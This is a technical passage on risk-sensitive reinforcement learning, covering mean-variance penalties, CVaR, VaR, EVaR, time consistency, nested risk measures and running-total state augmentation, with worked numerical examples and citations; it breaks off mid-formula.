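This failure requires fewer assumptions than Skalse and Abate's theorem about utilities of the return. It doesn't depend on the discount factor, because the only reward comes at time 0. It also occurs in a single environment that the designer knows completely. That environment is a tree, and in a tree a Markov reward can reproduce any utility of the return. Adding history to the state wouldn't help, because there is none at time 0.

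The example also works when the environment tosses the coin instead of the agent. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result, and then offers the same choice between 0 and 2. Of the four policies that don't randomise, the two that take the same amount after heads and tails have zero variance, and the other two have a variance of 1. As with the earlier task of using a different action in each of two states, no Markov reward can make both zero-variance policies better than both of the others.

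### How the strength of the aversion matters

With a mean-variance objective, the policy that picks b with probability p in the original example scores

2p − 4λp(1 − p).

| λ | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

For λ up to 0.5, the score rises with p, so the ordinary reward of 0 for a and 2 for b gives the same ranking. A Markov reward therefore expresses the goal, but only because the aversion to variance is too weak to change any comparison. For λ above 0.5, the score falls until p = 0.5 − 1/(4λ) and then rises, and no Markov reward gives that ranking.

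The threshold depends on the size of the prize. If b returns D instead of 2, the score rises throughout only when λ ≤ 1/D. A designer who switches from dollars to cents and keeps the same λ could therefore make an expressible goal inexpressible.

It also depends on how risky the actions are in themselves. Let the returns after a and b have means m_a and m_b and variances v_a and v_b. The variance of the mixture is

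(1 − p)v_a + pv_b + p(1 − p)(m_b − m_a)².

Only the last term is nonlinear in p, and it disappears when the two actions have equal means. For example, suppose action a always returns 1 and action b returns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean-variance score is then 1 − λp, and a Markov reward of 1 for a and 1 − λ for b expresses the goal for every λ. In this environment, the reward captures an aversion to variance, since an agent that maximised the mean would be indifferent between the two actions.

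### Is it reasonable to penalise variance?

With λ = 2, a certain return of 0 scores 0, and an even chance of 0 or 2 scores 1 − 2 = −1. The agent prefers the certain 0, even though the gamble can never leave it worse off. This violates dominance, the principle that improving some outcomes without worsening any others should not make a gamble less attractive. Exponential utility satisfies dominance at every level of risk aversion. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, list this principle, which they call monotonicity, among the properties that define "coherent" risk measures.

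The problem can lead to odd behaviour over several steps. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, note that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. In one example, a gamble gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent may then take another 1. If the variance must be zero, the best policy takes the extra 1 after a 0 and refuses it after a 1. The total is always 1, whereas an agent that always took the extra 1 would get 1 or 2. If variance is instead penalised with weight λ, refusing the extra 1 after a 1 is better when λ is above 2.

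Penalizing variance can be defended on the grounds that spread is sometimes a harm in itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a manufacturer that wants to deposit as much material as possible on a surface but also wants the components to be alike. An unusually thick coating may then be a defect, so a higher return isn't always better and there is less reason to respect dominance. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, add that the objective has a single parameter with a clear meaning and doesn't require modelling the whole distribution of returns. They say that engineers prefer it because it matches how they usually think about process variability. These are good reasons in manufacturing, but they don't explain why an investor should turn down a free chance of winning money.

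A designer can also avoid the problem by keeping λ small. Slightly raising one possible return x changes the score in proportion to 1 − 2λ(x − E[G]). If all returns lie in a range of width D and λ ≤ 1/(2D), this factor is never negative, so the agent never prefers a dominated gamble.

This restores dominance but doesn't make the goal expressible. Suppose a returns 4 for certain, b returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, and λ = 0.04, which is below the limit of 0.05. Both actions score 4, since b has mean 5 and variance 25. The even mixture has mean 4.5 and variance 12.75, so it scores 3.99. No Markov reward can rank the mixture below both actions, but with a reward that treats all these policies as equal, the designer would lose at most 0.01 in score.

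### Easy to compute, hard to optimise

Working out the variance for a given policy is easy. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gives the formula

V(s) = θ(s) + γ² Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′),

where V(s) is the variance of the return from state s, P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving to s′ under the policy, and θ(s) is the variance of the next reward plus the discounted mean return from the next state. The first term measures the uncertainty that the next step resolves, and the second measures what remains afterwards.

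The courier that tosses a fair coin at each step gets 10 if it delivers and a discounted mean return of 0.9 × 9.09 = 8.18 if it waits, so θ is 0.83. It waits half the time, so V = 0.83 + 0.81 × 0.5 × V, which makes V about 1.39.

An agent can also learn the variance from experience. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the mean return and the mean squared return for each state. After each step, it updates only the estimates for the state the agent has just visited. The mean squared return has its own recursion, which uses the mean return. Subtracting the square of the mean return from the mean squared return gives the variance.

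Finding the best policy is harder because standard methods improve a policy piece by piece. This works for expected return because a continuation that is at least as good as another from every state remains so when the same step precedes both. Sobel gives a small example in which this fails for variance. State 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and state 1 gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.5, so the return from state 2 is 2. In state 1, the agent can stay, move to state 2, or take a risky action that moves it there with probability α.

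Always staying and always moving both have zero variance from every state. If the agent takes the risky action once and then always moves, its return is 1 or 0.5, depending on whether the risky action succeeded, and the variance is α(1 − α)/4. If it always stays afterwards instead, its return is 1 or 0, and the variance is α(1 − α), four times as large. This difference comes from the two policies' mean returns, so it can't be predicted from their variances alone. Sobel concludes that policy improvement might not stop when applied to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and that if it does stop, the final policy might not be optimal.

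### The partition problem inside an environment

Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. They prove that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. No known algorithm answers such questions in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

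Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8, can be split into two groups with the same sum. They turn the list into an environment where, with probability one half, the task ends immediately with a total reward of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the total on this longer path is also 0, so the gains and losses must cancel, as they do when the agent gains 3 and 5 and loses 8. An algorithm that found zero-variance policies quickly would therefore also solve the splitting problem quickly.

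The hardness result concerns the worst case and depends on what information the policy can use. If the policy can depend only on the time and the current state, the problem remains hard even when all the numbers are small. If it can also depend on the running total and all rewards are whole numbers, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm that finds a policy with a given mean and a variance below a given limit. Its running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the rewards, which is practical when they are small but grows exponentially with their number of digits.

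The method replaces the variance with the mean squared return. In the example with returns of 0 and 2, let p be the probability of a return of 2. As p varies, the mean and variance trace an arch, (2p, 4p(1 − p)), while the mean and mean square trace a straight line, (2p, 4p). Linear programming can search the set of mean and mean-square pairs, but not the set of mean and variance pairs.

Limiting the variance also leads to different behaviour from penalising it. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider an action with mean 0 and variance 0, another with mean 1 and variance 1, and a variance limit of 0.5. Only the first action meets the limit by itself. Randomising helps here, because taking the second action with probability 0.25 raises the mean to 0.25 with a variance of only 0.44. Randomising never helps under a penalty, because the variance of a mixture is at least the average of the separate variances.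 Xia and Yu prove that with a penalty and a fixed number of steps, there is always an optimal policy that remembers the past and doesn't randomise.

### Variance of the reward at each step

Some researchers penalise the variation of individual rewards rather than that of their total. In 1989, *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* did this with nonlinear programs over visit frequencies. Bisi and colleagues define a similar quantity, reward volatility, as the variance of a single reward when steps are weighted by their discounted visit frequencies. They have in mind a trader whose bank checks positions daily and cannot wait for the annual result.

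Two paths can have the same return variance but very different reward volatility. Bisi and colleagues give a deterministic environment with two paths, where the rewards on the second path swing ten times as widely as those on the first. The discounted rewards cancel on both paths, so the return is always 0 and its variance is 0, but the volatility is a hundred times higher on the second path. If that path carries a slightly larger bonus, a mean-variance agent always takes it, while an agent that penalises volatility may not.

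Low volatility guarantees low variance of the return. Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance is at most the volatility divided by (1 − γ)². But the bound can be loose. If an agent receives 0 or 2 at every step by an independent coin toss and γ = 0.9, the bound is 19 times the true variance.

Volatility is easier to handle because it has no covariance terms between rewards at different times. For a given policy, it satisfies a linear recursion in which each step contributes the squared difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. But that average changes with the policy, so volatility does not reduce to an expected Markov reward. In a one-state environment where the agent receives 2 with probability p and 0 otherwise at every step, the volatility is 4p(1 − p), the same arch-shaped function of p as before.

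### Recent algorithms

Xia and Yu use the fact that variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any fixed number y, and that the best y is the mean. The mean-variance score is therefore

max over y of E[G − λ(G − y)²].

For a fixed y, this is the expected value of a quadratic function of the return, so dynamic programming can find the best policy once the state includes the running total of rewards. Their algorithm sets y to the current policy's mean return, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats. It stops after finitely many rounds, but the resulting policy may be only locally optimal.

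The algorithm can get stuck when choosing between 0 and 2. Suppose λ = 2 and the algorithm starts from action a, so y = 0. The quadratic function then gives 0 for a and 2 − 8 = −6 for b, so the algorithm keeps a and stops with a score of 0. If it starts from b, it keeps b and scores 2. With λ below 0.5, it would move from a to b. The algorithm gets stuck because of the same dip that no Markov reward can reproduce.

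Xia and Yu give a condition under which the algorithm finds the global optimum, and show that the standard problem of choosing investments over several periods meets this condition. In their experiments, the algorithm found the global optimum for investment and queueing problems but only local optima for an inventory problem. For undiscounted tasks that never end, *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports a method that reaches the global optimum after finitely many iterations.

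Control engineers study a more structured case, in which the state changes linearly apart from random disturbances and the costs are quadratic. *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR* (Teng, Wang and Gao, 2026) derives an exact formula for the variance of the total discounted cost when the disturbances are symmetric around zero. Gradient descent finds the best controller in this setting when only the mean matters, but the properties behind that guarantee fail when the objective includes variance. Teng, Wang and Gao also use gradient descent to adjust the controller, but they prove convergence only to a stationary point of a modified objective, where small adjustments bring no first-order improvement.

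Most learning algorithms for larger problems train one estimator for the mean return and another for its variance. Panda and colleagues do without the variance estimator. Their penalty is either how much the estimates of the mean fluctuate during training or how much several copies of the mean estimator disagree when trained on different random halves of the data. In a case study on manufacturing superconductors, one version reduced the standard deviation of the return by 63% and the variability of the product's critical current by 74%.

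These reductions are large, but the method changes the goal. An estimate can settle even where returns remain highly variable, and the convergence proof requires only that the penalty stay bounded, not that it approach the true variance. In the version based on Q-learning, which learns a value for each state and action, the algorithm also subtracts the penalty at every step. Once the penalties settle, it is solving an ordinary problem whose Markov reward is R(s, a) minus a penalty for that state and action. It can therefore reduce variance in practice, but it can't reproduce the mean-variance ranking where no Markov reward does.

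*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) replaces the variance penalty with an average that gives more weight to low returns. If two distributions have the same mean, this measure favors the less spread-out one. The version used in training preserves this preference only up to an error that depends on how much of the estimated probability falls on single values. Weighted averages of this kind, with no negative weights, never rank a certain 0 above an even chance of 0 or 2, so they avoid the dominance objection, as do tail averages such as CVaR.

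## Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α scores a policy by its average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, note that banking regulation has adopted such measures, and list applications of risk-averse learning to self-driving cars, the timing of liver transplants and HIV treatment.

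CVaR builds on value at risk (VaR), a simpler measure that marks where the tail ends. VaR is the largest number z such that the return falls below z with probability at most α. Suppose α = 1/2 and a gamble returns 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise. The return is below 2 only a quarter of the time and never above 2, so VaR is 2. The worst half of the outcomes has probability 1/4 at 0 and 1/4 at 2, so CVaR, their average, is 1. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of 0, VaR would still be 2, but CVaR would drop to −499.

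VaR can also discourage people from spreading their risks. Suppose that two independent investments each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise break even. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0. Someone who puts half the money into each loses at least 50 with probability 0.078, so VaR falls to −50. CVaR instead rises from −80 to −51.6, because losing the full 100 has become very unlikely.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) lists four properties that make a risk functional coherent. Improving outcomes never lowers the score. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the score, and multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. A blend of two investments scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores. CVaR has all four, but VaR lacks the last.

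R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that most algorithms rely on:

CVaR(G) = max over b of { b − E[(b − G)₊]/α }.

The variable b is a target for the return, and (b − G)₊ is the shortfall, which equals b − G when the return falls below the target and 0 otherwise. Raising b by a small amount adds that amount through the first term and subtracts P(G < b)/α times that amount through the second. The total increases until the probability of falling below the target reaches α, so the best target is VaR. For the gamble on 0 or 2, the best target is 2. The return falls below it by 2 a quarter of the time, so the formula gives 2 − 0.5/0.5 = 1.

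### A ranking that no Markov reward gives

Let the agent choose once between action A, which returns 1 for certain, and action B, which is the gamble on 0 or 2. At α = 1/2 both score 1. If the agent picks B with probability p, the return is 0 with probability p/4, 1 with probability 1 − p, and 2 with probability 3p/4. A target of 1 then gives 1 − p/2 in the formula, and a target of 2 gives p. No other target does better than both, so

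CVaR = max(1 − p/2, p).

The conditional value at risk falls from 1 at p = 0 to 2/3 at p = 2/3, then rises back to 1 at p = 1. With B alone, half of the tail consists of returns of 2. At p = 2/3, A's returns of 1 have replaced every 2 in the tail, but B's zeros remain. By the one-choice test, no Markov reward gives this ranking. As in the variance example, changing the discount factor or adding history to the state makes no difference.

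For any fixed target, the expression inside the maximum is an expected value, so its graph against p is a straight line. CVaR is the highest of these lines at each p, which is why its graph can dip below the line joining two actions but never rise above it. Tossing a coin to choose between two actions therefore never scores more than the average of their scores. This is compatible with the fourth property of coherent measures, because dividing money between two investments is different from tossing a coin and putting everything into one.

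The goal fails in this environment at every α except 1/4 and 1. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, which a Markov reward expresses. At α = 1/4, the score is 1 − p, so a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives the right ranking. Between these levels, the score falls and then rises as p increases. Below 1/4, it falls to 0 at p = 4α and stays there.

The dip matters more here than in the mean-variance example, where treating tied actions as equivalent lowered the objective by at most 0.01. If A and B are equally good under a Markov reward, training could settle on a mixture whose CVaR is a third below the best attainable value.

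VaR fails the test more crudely. At α = 1/2, it is 1 when p < 2/3 and 2 when p ≥ 2/3. Under VaR, a policy that never picks B and one that picks B half the time are therefore equally good, but one that always picks B is better.

### The value of memory

The best policy for CVaR may need to remember what has happened. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four steps and no discounting. The agent first receives either 0 or 1, with equal probability. Either way, it then reaches the same state and chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. With α = 1/4, the four policies that don't randomise score as follows.

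| After receiving 0 | After receiving 1 | Total returns, with probabilities | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| gamble | gamble | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| safe | gamble | 0.5 (1/2), 1 (1/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| gamble | safe | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

The best policy gambles after receiving 0 and takes the safe reward after receiving 1, whereas an agent with square-root utility tends to do the opposite. The difference comes from the target, which is 1.5 under the best policy. If the agent has received 1, the safe reward brings its total exactly to the target, and anything more would not improve the score. If it has received 0, the safe reward always leaves it 1 short, while the gamble leaves it 1.5 short only a quarter of the time.

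Wang and colleagues state that every policy without memory scores 0.5. This is true of the two that don't randomise, but a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the safe reward and the gamble scores only 0.375. Their conclusion still holds, because randomising never raises CVaR above the average of the options' CVaRs.

If the state recorded the first reward, a stationary policy could reach 0.75, but there might still be no Markov reward that ranks policies correctly, as the choice between A and B shows. The shortfall below a fixed target is a function of the return, but the best target depends on the policy's whole distribution of returns. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott's method therefore adds the running total to the state and searches over targets separately.

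### Plans that change on review

Suppose the agent in this example receives 0, reaches the choice, and recomputes CVaR at level 1/4 over the remaining rewards. The gamble gives 0 with probability 1/4, so its CVaR is 0, compared with 0.5 for the safe reward. The agent now plays safe, although the best plan at the start was to gamble. It also plays safe after receiving 1, because adding 1 to every outcome doesn't change the comparison. An agent that replans this way therefore always plays safe, and its CVaR measured from the start is 0.5 instead of 0.75.

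A goal is time-consistent if a plan that is best at the start remains best when the agent reconsiders later. CVaR at a fixed level is not time-consistent, so the agent may later come to prefer a different plan. This reversal doesn't come from discounting, unlike the one Osogami describes.

The inconsistency arises because the worst quarter of outcomes changes once the first reward is known. Under the best plan, the total is always 1.5 after a first reward of 1, so all the bad totals follow a first reward of 0. Half of all outcomes follow a 0, so the worst quarter overall can be the worst half of those. At level 1/2 the gamble scores 0.75 and the safe reward 0.5, so an agent that raised its level from 1/4 to 1/2 after a 0 would keep to the plan. After a 1, the matching level is 0, where only the worst case counts, and playing safe is best.

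If the designer cares about the total from the start, the original plan serves that goal even though it is time-inconsistent, and replanning later at the old level undermines the goal. Time inconsistency does make planning harder in practice, because dynamic programming computes later choices first and so requires a way to determine which level will apply to them.

### Splitting the risk level between states

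One popular answer adds the current risk level to the state, in place of the running total. The level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running total can be any number. The method uses a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, for which Hau and colleagues give a short new proof. If the agent reaches state s next with probability p_s, then

CVaR at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζ_s · (CVaR at level αζ_s/p_s of the return from s).

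The weight ζ_s is the share of the overall tail that passes through s. The weights sum to 1, and αζ_s cannot exceed p_s, because the part of the tail that passes through s can't be more probable than s itself. In the four-step example, assigning the whole tail to the cases that began with 0 sets their level at (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, as above.

The formula is correct for a fixed policy. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed using it to find the best policy by choosing the best action separately for each state and level. Many papers adopted the method, including one on planning the motion of automated vehicles. Researchers generally believed it would find the best policy if they divided the range of levels finely enough.

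Hau and colleagues disprove this with an environment that needs only one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1 the agent can take a risky action, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or a safe action, which gives 0. The CVaR level is 1/2. With the risky action, the worst half of the outcomes contains −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is −14. With the safe action, the worst half is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. Mixing the two actions can't raise the CVaR above 0, so 0 is the best possible score.

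The recursion, however, gives 4. The table lists the value of the weighted sum for several weights ζ on state 1.

| Weight ζ on state 1 | Risky action | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The correct procedure finds the lowest value for each action and then picks the better action, which gives 0. The recursion picks the better action for each weight and then finds the lowest value, which gives 4.

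This can be viewed as a game in which the agent picks the action and an imaginary opponent picks the weights. Under CVaR, the opponent responds to the agent's policy. The recursion reverses the order, so the agent can answer a weight of 1 with the risky action and a weight of 0.4 with the safe one. No real policy can do this, because the weights are part of the calculation and the agent never observes them. The two orders give the same value if the game has a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Earlier work had assumed that a saddle point always exists, but here the two values differ by 4, a difference called the saddle-point gap.

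Dividing the levels more finely doesn't close the gap, because the table already uses exact values. The recursion can also fail to identify the best action. At ζ = 0.6 the level in state 1 is 0.6, where both actions score exactly 0, so an agent could break the tie by choosing the risky action and end up with −14.

Hau and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the error because the formula works for evaluating policies. Their counterexample proves that the method can fail, but doesn't show how often or how badly it fails in practice. The error does not affect methods that add the running total.

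### Entropic value at risk, and how VaR escapes

The imaginary opponent also gives another definition of CVaR. It is the lowest mean return that the opponent can produce by reweighting the outcomes, if no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, replaces this cap with a limit on the overall distortion. The opponent may choose any distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most ln(1/α). Equivalently,

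EVaR(G) = highest value over β > 0 of { −ln E[e^(−βG)]/β + (ln α)/β }.

The first term is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility with risk aversion β, and the second lowers the value because ln α is negative. Any reweighting that satisfies CVaR's cap also satisfies EVaR's limit, so EVaR is never higher than CVaR. For the gamble on 0 or 2 at level 1/2, EVaR is about 0.38 and CVaR is 1.

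Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed a recursion for EVaR in 2022 with the same levels αζ_s/p_s as for CVaR. Hau and colleagues use an environment with a single action to show that the recursion can overestimate EVaR even for a fixed policy. The opponent can use its distortion limit to change both which states occur and what happens within them. The overestimate arises because the proposed levels force the opponent to use exactly the same total in every state, including states where the reward is certain and distortion has no effect. The corrected formula limits only the average over states, so the opponent can use less in some states and more in others. This formula still works only for evaluating a fixed policy, because EVaR has a saddle-point gap like CVaR's when the agent also chooses actions.

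VaR has no such gap. A policy has a VaR of at least z if its return falls below z with probability at most α. The agent can divide this allowed probability of failure between the next states. Each division gives a lowest VaR among those states at their allotted levels, and Hau and colleagues prove that the VaR at level α is the highest such value over all divisions. The agent maximises over both divisions and actions, so the order of the two maximisations makes no difference.

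In the environment with states 1 and 2, both actions have a VaR of 10 at level 1/2, and the VaR recursion also gives 10. The recursion can assign the whole allowance to state 1, where the agent may then fail every time, while state 2 always yields 10.

A recursion for VaR already existed, but Hau and colleagues corrected its treatment of ties. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. VaR takes the upper end, 1, but the earlier work took the lower end, 0. The rule for the lower end is slightly different because it requires the total of the allotted failures to stay strictly below α.

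Dynamic programming can therefore optimise VaR exactly, although no Markov reward expresses it even in the choice between A and B. VaR is tractable because it counts failures without regard to their size, which is also its weakness as a measure of risk.

### Learning from the worst trajectories

Many practical algorithms keep the original state and accept that the resulting policy has no memory. They use policy gradients, which means that they run the current policy many times and adjust its parameters in the direction that seems to raise the score. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe the standard version for CVaR. The algorithm samples N trajectories with returns R₁, R₂ and so on, and estimates the level-α quantile q of these returns. The estimated gradient is

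1/(αN) · Σ (Rᵢ − q) · ∇ log π(actions in trajectory i),

where the sum includes only trajectories with returns of at most q, and π gives the probabilities of the actions that the agent took. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, each update makes the actions in the worst trajectories less likely, in proportion to how far their returns fell below q.

With α = 0.05 and 1,000 trajectories, the algorithm learns only from the 50 or so with the lowest returns. It can discard all its successes, a problem that Ido Greenberg and colleagues named "blindness to success" in 2022. Sometimes it learns nothing. For example, if a robot completes a task in 10% of its attempts, for a return of 10, and otherwise gets 0, then the worst 50 returns and q are all 0, so the gradient is zero despite about 100 successes.

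Learning from a fixed set of recorded trajectories is also harder at small levels. Wang and colleagues study optimized certainty equivalents, a family of scores that replaces the shortfall term in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with the expected value of some utility of G − b. For CVaR of the total return, their bound on the learned policy's error is proportional to 1/α and shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors and a rounding error. Keeping the same bound when α is halved therefore takes about four times as much data.

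Luo and Delage discuss several earlier remedies. Greenberg and colleagues sampled dangerous situations more often, which requires some control over the environment's randomness. Another method mixes the policy with one trained for expected return, and works mainly when cautious and ordinary behaviour match in most states. A third caps each trajectory's return at a target quantile and distributes the capped return as a reward at each step. Every trajectory then contributes to learning, but each reward depends on the return accumulated so far, so it isn't a Markov reward on the original state.

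Their own method uses the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. They replace part of the CVaR objective with this average, which leaves the objective the same for any policy but gives a second way to estimate its gradient. Unlike CVaR, VaR has a recursion that an agent can learn using every step of every trajectory.

For each state s and level β, the VaR algorithm keeps an estimate v(s, β) of the β-quantile of future returns. After a reward r and a move to state s′, it draws a random level u between 0 and 1 and compares the sample r + γv(s′, u) with v(s, β). In the simplest version, with a small step size α, it raises the estimate by αβ if the sample is at least as high and lowers it by α(1 − β) otherwise. These changes balance when the sample falls below the estimate with probability β, as the definition of the quantile requires, so good trajectories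 affect learning as much as bad ones.

The version for choosing actions picks a separate action for each level, so an agent following it would have to track its level. Luo and Delage modify the method to train a single policy that depends only on the current state. Their modified method substantially improved on the standard CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed other existing methods in experiments on problems where they could check whether behaviour was risk-averse.

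This makes better use of data, but the policies still have no memory. In the four-step example, no algorithm of this kind can find a policy that scores above 0.5. The lack of memory doesn't lower the best achievable score in environments where some policy without memory is optimal.

### Applying the risk functional at every step

Nested risk measures restore dynamic programming by changing the goal, as the recursive version of exponential utility does. They replace the static goal, which applies a risk functional ρ once to the total return, with a recursion:

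V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ · ρ(V(s′)) }.

This recursion is the ordinary Bellman equation when ρ is the mean. When ρ is CVaR at level α, each state's value depends on the worst fraction α of next states. Grand-Clément shows that, for γ below 1, the fixed-policy version of the recursion has exactly one solution whenever ρ satisfies the first two properties of coherent measures. The goal is time-consistent because the recursion defines it in terms of the agent's later evaluations.

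In the four-step example, an agent with nested CVaR at level 1/4 always plays safe, like the agent that replanned. It now follows its goal consistently, but that goal no longer favors the policy whose static CVaR is 0.75.

Nested measures are closely connected to robust Markov decision processes, which keep an ordinary reward but allow the transition probabilities to vary within a set. The agent maximises its expected return under the worst probabilities in that set. For nested CVaR, an opponent chooses the probabilities and may multiply that of any next state by up to 1/α at every step. The opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices for others. This property, which Grand-Clément calls sa-rectangularity, allows dynamic programming to find an optimal policy that needs no memory.

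Static CVaR also corresponds to a robust problem, but a much harder one. The product of the opponent's multipliers over the entire trajectory may not exceed 1/α, so its options at each step depend on the multipliers it chose earlier, in other states. With α = 1/4 and two random steps, the nested opponent can make a trajectory up to 16 times as likely, and the static opponent at most 4 times.

Expected Markov rewards still cannot express the nested goal. Suppose chance leads the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the agent collects 1 with probability p in the first room and q in the second. Wang and colleagues' recursion averages over the agent's own random choices, so the rooms are worth p and q, and nested CVaR at level 1/2 is the smaller of p and q. The policies that collect in neither room, only in the first, or only in the second all score 0, while the policy that collects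 in both scores 1. The expected return of a Markov reward is a constant plus separate terms for p and q. If the first three policies tie, both terms must be zero, so the fourth policy ties with them. The robust form keeps the reward Markov and expresses the goal by replacing the expectation with a worst case.

### What time consistency costs

Nested scores can depend on when the agent learns the outcome, even if it can't act on the information. Action B returns 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise. If a single random event determines the result, its nested CVaR at level 1/2 is 1. Suppose instead that two fair coins determine it, where heads on the first pays 2, and after tails the second coin decides between 0 and 2. The nested CVaR after tails is 0, so the nested CVaR at the start is also 0, even though the distribution of returns is the same.

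Nesting can also make an agent less cautious. Suppose a fair coin leads either to a certain 0 or to a gamble that returns −10 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. At level 1/2 the gamble has a CVaR of 6, so the certain 0 is the worse half and the nested score is 0. Static CVaR is −1 because it includes the rare loss of 10. Wang and colleagues describe the nested approach as too aggressive in some cases, too conservative in others, and harder to interpret, especially for CVaR.

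A designer may therefore want a risk measure that is time-consistent and depends only on the distribution of the return. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, the only nested measures with both properties belong to the entropic family, the certainty equivalents under exponential utility. This family includes the mean and the worst case as its limits when risk aversion goes to zero and to infinity.

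A short argument shows why this holds for undiscounted returns, given some conditions besides the two properties. The score must equal the outcome when the outcome is certain, rise strictly when outcomes improve, vary continuously with the distribution, and increase by c when every outcome increases by c. It must also be consistent for every possible two-stage gamble, because other scores may happen to be consistent in one small environment.

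Suppose that two gambles X and Y have the same score, and that a coin toss decides whether the agent faces X or a third gamble Z. Time consistency lets the agent replace X by its score when it evaluates the toss, so replacing X by Y doesn't change the result. Because the score depends only on the distribution, this is true whether the coin lands before the other uncertainty is resolved or at the same time. This is the independence axiom for gambles with equal scores. Together with continuity and strict improvement, it makes the score the certainty equivalent of some utility function. The condition on adding a constant then leaves only linear and exponential utility functions, by the same calculation that identified the goals dynamic programming can optimise. Risk aversion rules out the exponentials that favour risk. The argument doesn't cover the worst-case score, because improving a good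 outcome doesn't raise it, but that score meets all the other requirements except continuity.

The entropic family can also be described in terms of an opponent, who may choose any reweighting but incurs a penalty proportional to its Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of a whole trajectory is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the expected total penalty is the same whether it is applied once at the end or step by step. CVaR's cap on the product of multipliers doesn't split into steps in this way.

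Grand-Clément notes that only the mean and the worst case remain if the designer also wants a coherent measure. Coherence requires the score to double when every return doubles, but under exponential utility, doubling the returns has the same effect as doubling the agent's risk aversion. Only zero risk aversion, which gives the mean, and infinite risk aversion, which gives the worst case, stay the same when doubled.

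## Adding the running total to the state

In the four-step example, the best policy for CVaR gambles after a first reward of 0 and plays safe after a first reward of 1. An agent can follow this policy if it remembers how much it has gathered. The main remedy for risk-sensitive goals therefore adds an extra number c, the running total, to the state. After each reward r, the agent updates it to

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

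Without discounting, c is the sum of the rewards so far. With discounting, dividing by γ keeps c in the units of the next step. One unit of reward now is worth as much as 1/γ units received at the next step, so past rewards must count for more in c as time passes.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with γ = 0.5 and rewards of 1, −3 and 1, with no rewards after that. The return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.

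| Time | c | Reward | New c | Return still to come | c plus return still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −2 |

The last column doubles at every step. In general,

cₜ + Gₜ = (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ,

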